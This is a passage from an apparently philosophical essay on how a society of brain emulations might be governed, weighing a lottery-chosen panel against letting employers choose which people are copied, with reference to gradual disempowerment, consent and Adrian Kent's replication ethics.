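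*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical reply to Kulveit and colleagues, disputes the economic part of their argument. It argues that people who lose their wages can still own capital. If AI workers earn only subsistence wages, capital income will far exceed those wages, and if they earn more, governments can tax them. The reply predicts that power will probably be concentrated among a few people rather than lost by everyone. It also argues that people could respond to a gradual loss of influence as it happened, when they would understand the problem much better than they do now.

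The point about capital applies well to a panel with a large fund, but the rest of the reply is less reassuring. A few people keeping power might count as success if the alternative is humanity losing control altogether, but a representative panel has failed if only a few of its members keep any influence. The reply also assumes AI systems that mostly do what their owners want, whereas Ana's copies would have wants of their own and could vote, sue and go on strike.

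Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the loss of power but leave out feedback that slows it, such as organised resistance. Small clans would presumably notice that they were losing power, and might form parties, recruit allies within the large clans or refuse to cooperate while the government still needed them.

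Jedlička also stresses that people act on their beliefs about a situation, and gives the example of a bank that fails because its customers expect it to. The panel's authority might be vulnerable in the same way. Each large clan might obey for years because it expected the other nine to enforce the law, then disobey as soon as it expected them to stop enforcing it. If so, the panel could look secure until shortly before it lost control.

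Hanson is more optimistic about people who no longer work. He compares biological humans in an emulation economy to today's retirees, whom others rarely kill or rob. The comparison is encouraging, but retirees have working children and make up a large part of the electorate. Idle panel members might have neither advantage.

A panel would probably find it easier to keep an income than control. Shulman and Bostrom describe a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99 percent of all resources and humans get 0.01 percent, which could give both sides most of what they want because the total would be so large. In an economy of a trillion emulations, 0.01 percent would support 100,000 copies of each of 1,000 panel members. The large clans could easily afford that, and it might cost them less than a fight. They would have much more reason to resist a panel that could tax them at will. The British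 royal family, which Shulman and Bostrom mention as an expensive minority that many people think it acceptable to preserve, has kept its palaces for centuries after losing most of its power over the law.

### The case for letting employers choose

Perhaps the panel shouldn't keep control. Everyone directly involved in the growth of Ana's clan may have agreed to it. She agreed to the copying, her copies think their lives are worth living, lenders risked their own money and clients chose to hire her. Hanson compares accepting many poorer copies instead of one richer self to accepting the expense of having children. On this view, the ten large clans have earned their positions through millions of voluntary agreements, and it isn't clear why a lottery held before any of them existed should overrule those agreements.

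Hiring even does better than the lottery by the standards that favour a panel. The panel depends heavily on the kind of hypothetical consent that John Simmons thought insufficient, since most people affected by the draw would never have agreed to it. A client who hires Ana has actually consented and can replace her the next day if her work gets worse, whereas a permanent panel has no way to correct a bad draw.

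A fixed panel would also turn away better candidates through no fault of their own. If someone outside it could be the best surgeon in the world, the rule would deny her the work and her patients the treatment. Equal quotas would reduce output, and much of the loss would be cheaper medicine and legal advice for people whom a panel of volunteers might represent poorly anyway.

This is a strong case for letting employers decide who does a job, but hiring also affects people who took no part in it. A company with 10,000 vacancies makes 10,000 choices about who will live in a city. A neighbour with no money to spend makes no such choices and may never hire a lawyer, but still has to live under laws that Ana's 90,000 copies help to pass.

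The copies' consent is also weaker evidence than it seems. Employers and lenders keep copying people who agree to their terms, so after enough rounds nearly everyone will come from a clan that agrees. Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent can't reliably protect digital minds if an unusually compliant person can copy themselves into "an enormous exploited underclass". They also argue that unregulated selection would override the values of existing electorates in favour of whatever reproduces best in the very short run.

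With one vote per emulation, a lawyer who loses work to Ana also loses political power to her. A defender of the market could reply that people have never had a veto over their competitors, and that typists didn't get to vote on whether offices should buy word processors. But typists who lost their jobs didn't lose political power to word processors, which couldn't vote.

That harm comes from linking votes to employment, so a society could avoid it by giving votes to templates while still letting employers choose workers. Copies of the best surgeon could then treat everyone without also governing them. This would answer most of the objection about people who had no say, provided that the large clans accepted laws made largely by others. But it would leave the copies in those clans with very little say over their own lives.

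### Whether another copy adds as much as another person

One argument for free copying is that it creates more people whose lives are worth living. The physicist Adrian Kent questions in *Replication Ethics* (2019) whether copies of the same person add as much value as different people would.

Kent imagines that Alice, Bob and others are all 21 and terminally ill, and that technicians can scan their brains before they die. The technicians can either run Alice's life many times or run each person's life once. Every life would be equally good, and every emulation would run on an isolated computer with no effect on the outside world. Alice would have the same experiences in each run and would never learn about the other runs.

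If each life has a fixed value and values add up, running Alice a thousand times is as good as running a thousand different people once each, and it would be cheaper because it needs only one scan. Kent describes two intuitions against this. *Replication futility* is the view that running Alice again adds nothing. *Replication inferiority* is the weaker view that it adds less than running someone new.

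One argument for futility is that if conscious experience depends only on how a system processes information, identical runs may amount to a single set of experiences. The case for inferiority can rest partly on fairness, because it seems unjust to give Alice a thousand lives and the others none. Kent also finds it hard to believe that creating a billion identical Alices would be as good as creating a billion different people. Tiny differences between the Alices wouldn't change this much, since a life in which one patch of colour looks slightly different is still almost the same life.

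Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience. This contradicts one argument that repeating experiences is futile. But as Kent notes, someone could accept that the second run has its own experiences and still think that repeating them adds no value.

Most members of a clan would differ from one another. Two copies of Ana with different clients, friends and careers would soon have quite different lives, though a thousand copies that each spent an hour checking similar contracts might not. Kent has no formula for how similar two lives must be before the second adds less.

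Futility gives little support to equal shares. If only the first copy in each clan counts, a population with ten huge clans and 990 small ones is as valuable as one with 1,000 equal clans, and value falls only if a clan dies out. Inferiority is a better argument for equality. Suppose, as an invented example, that a clan's value rises with the square root of its size, so that four copies count as much as two different people. A million emulations divided equally among 1,000 clans would then be worth about 2.4 times as much as the same number divided as in the voting example. Free copying would have to support about six times as many emulations to make up the difference.

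Kent urges great caution about applying such reasoning to people alive today. He suggests treating any two existing humans as infinitely different for practical purposes, and warns that other measures could become an excuse to dehumanise disliked groups. Clans would face the same danger. His thought experiment concerns which lives to create, and someone who doubts that the ninety-thousandth copy of Ana was worth making still has no reason to mistreat her. A voting rule that gives her only a tiny fraction of a vote needs a different justification, such as stopping people from copying themselves to win elections.
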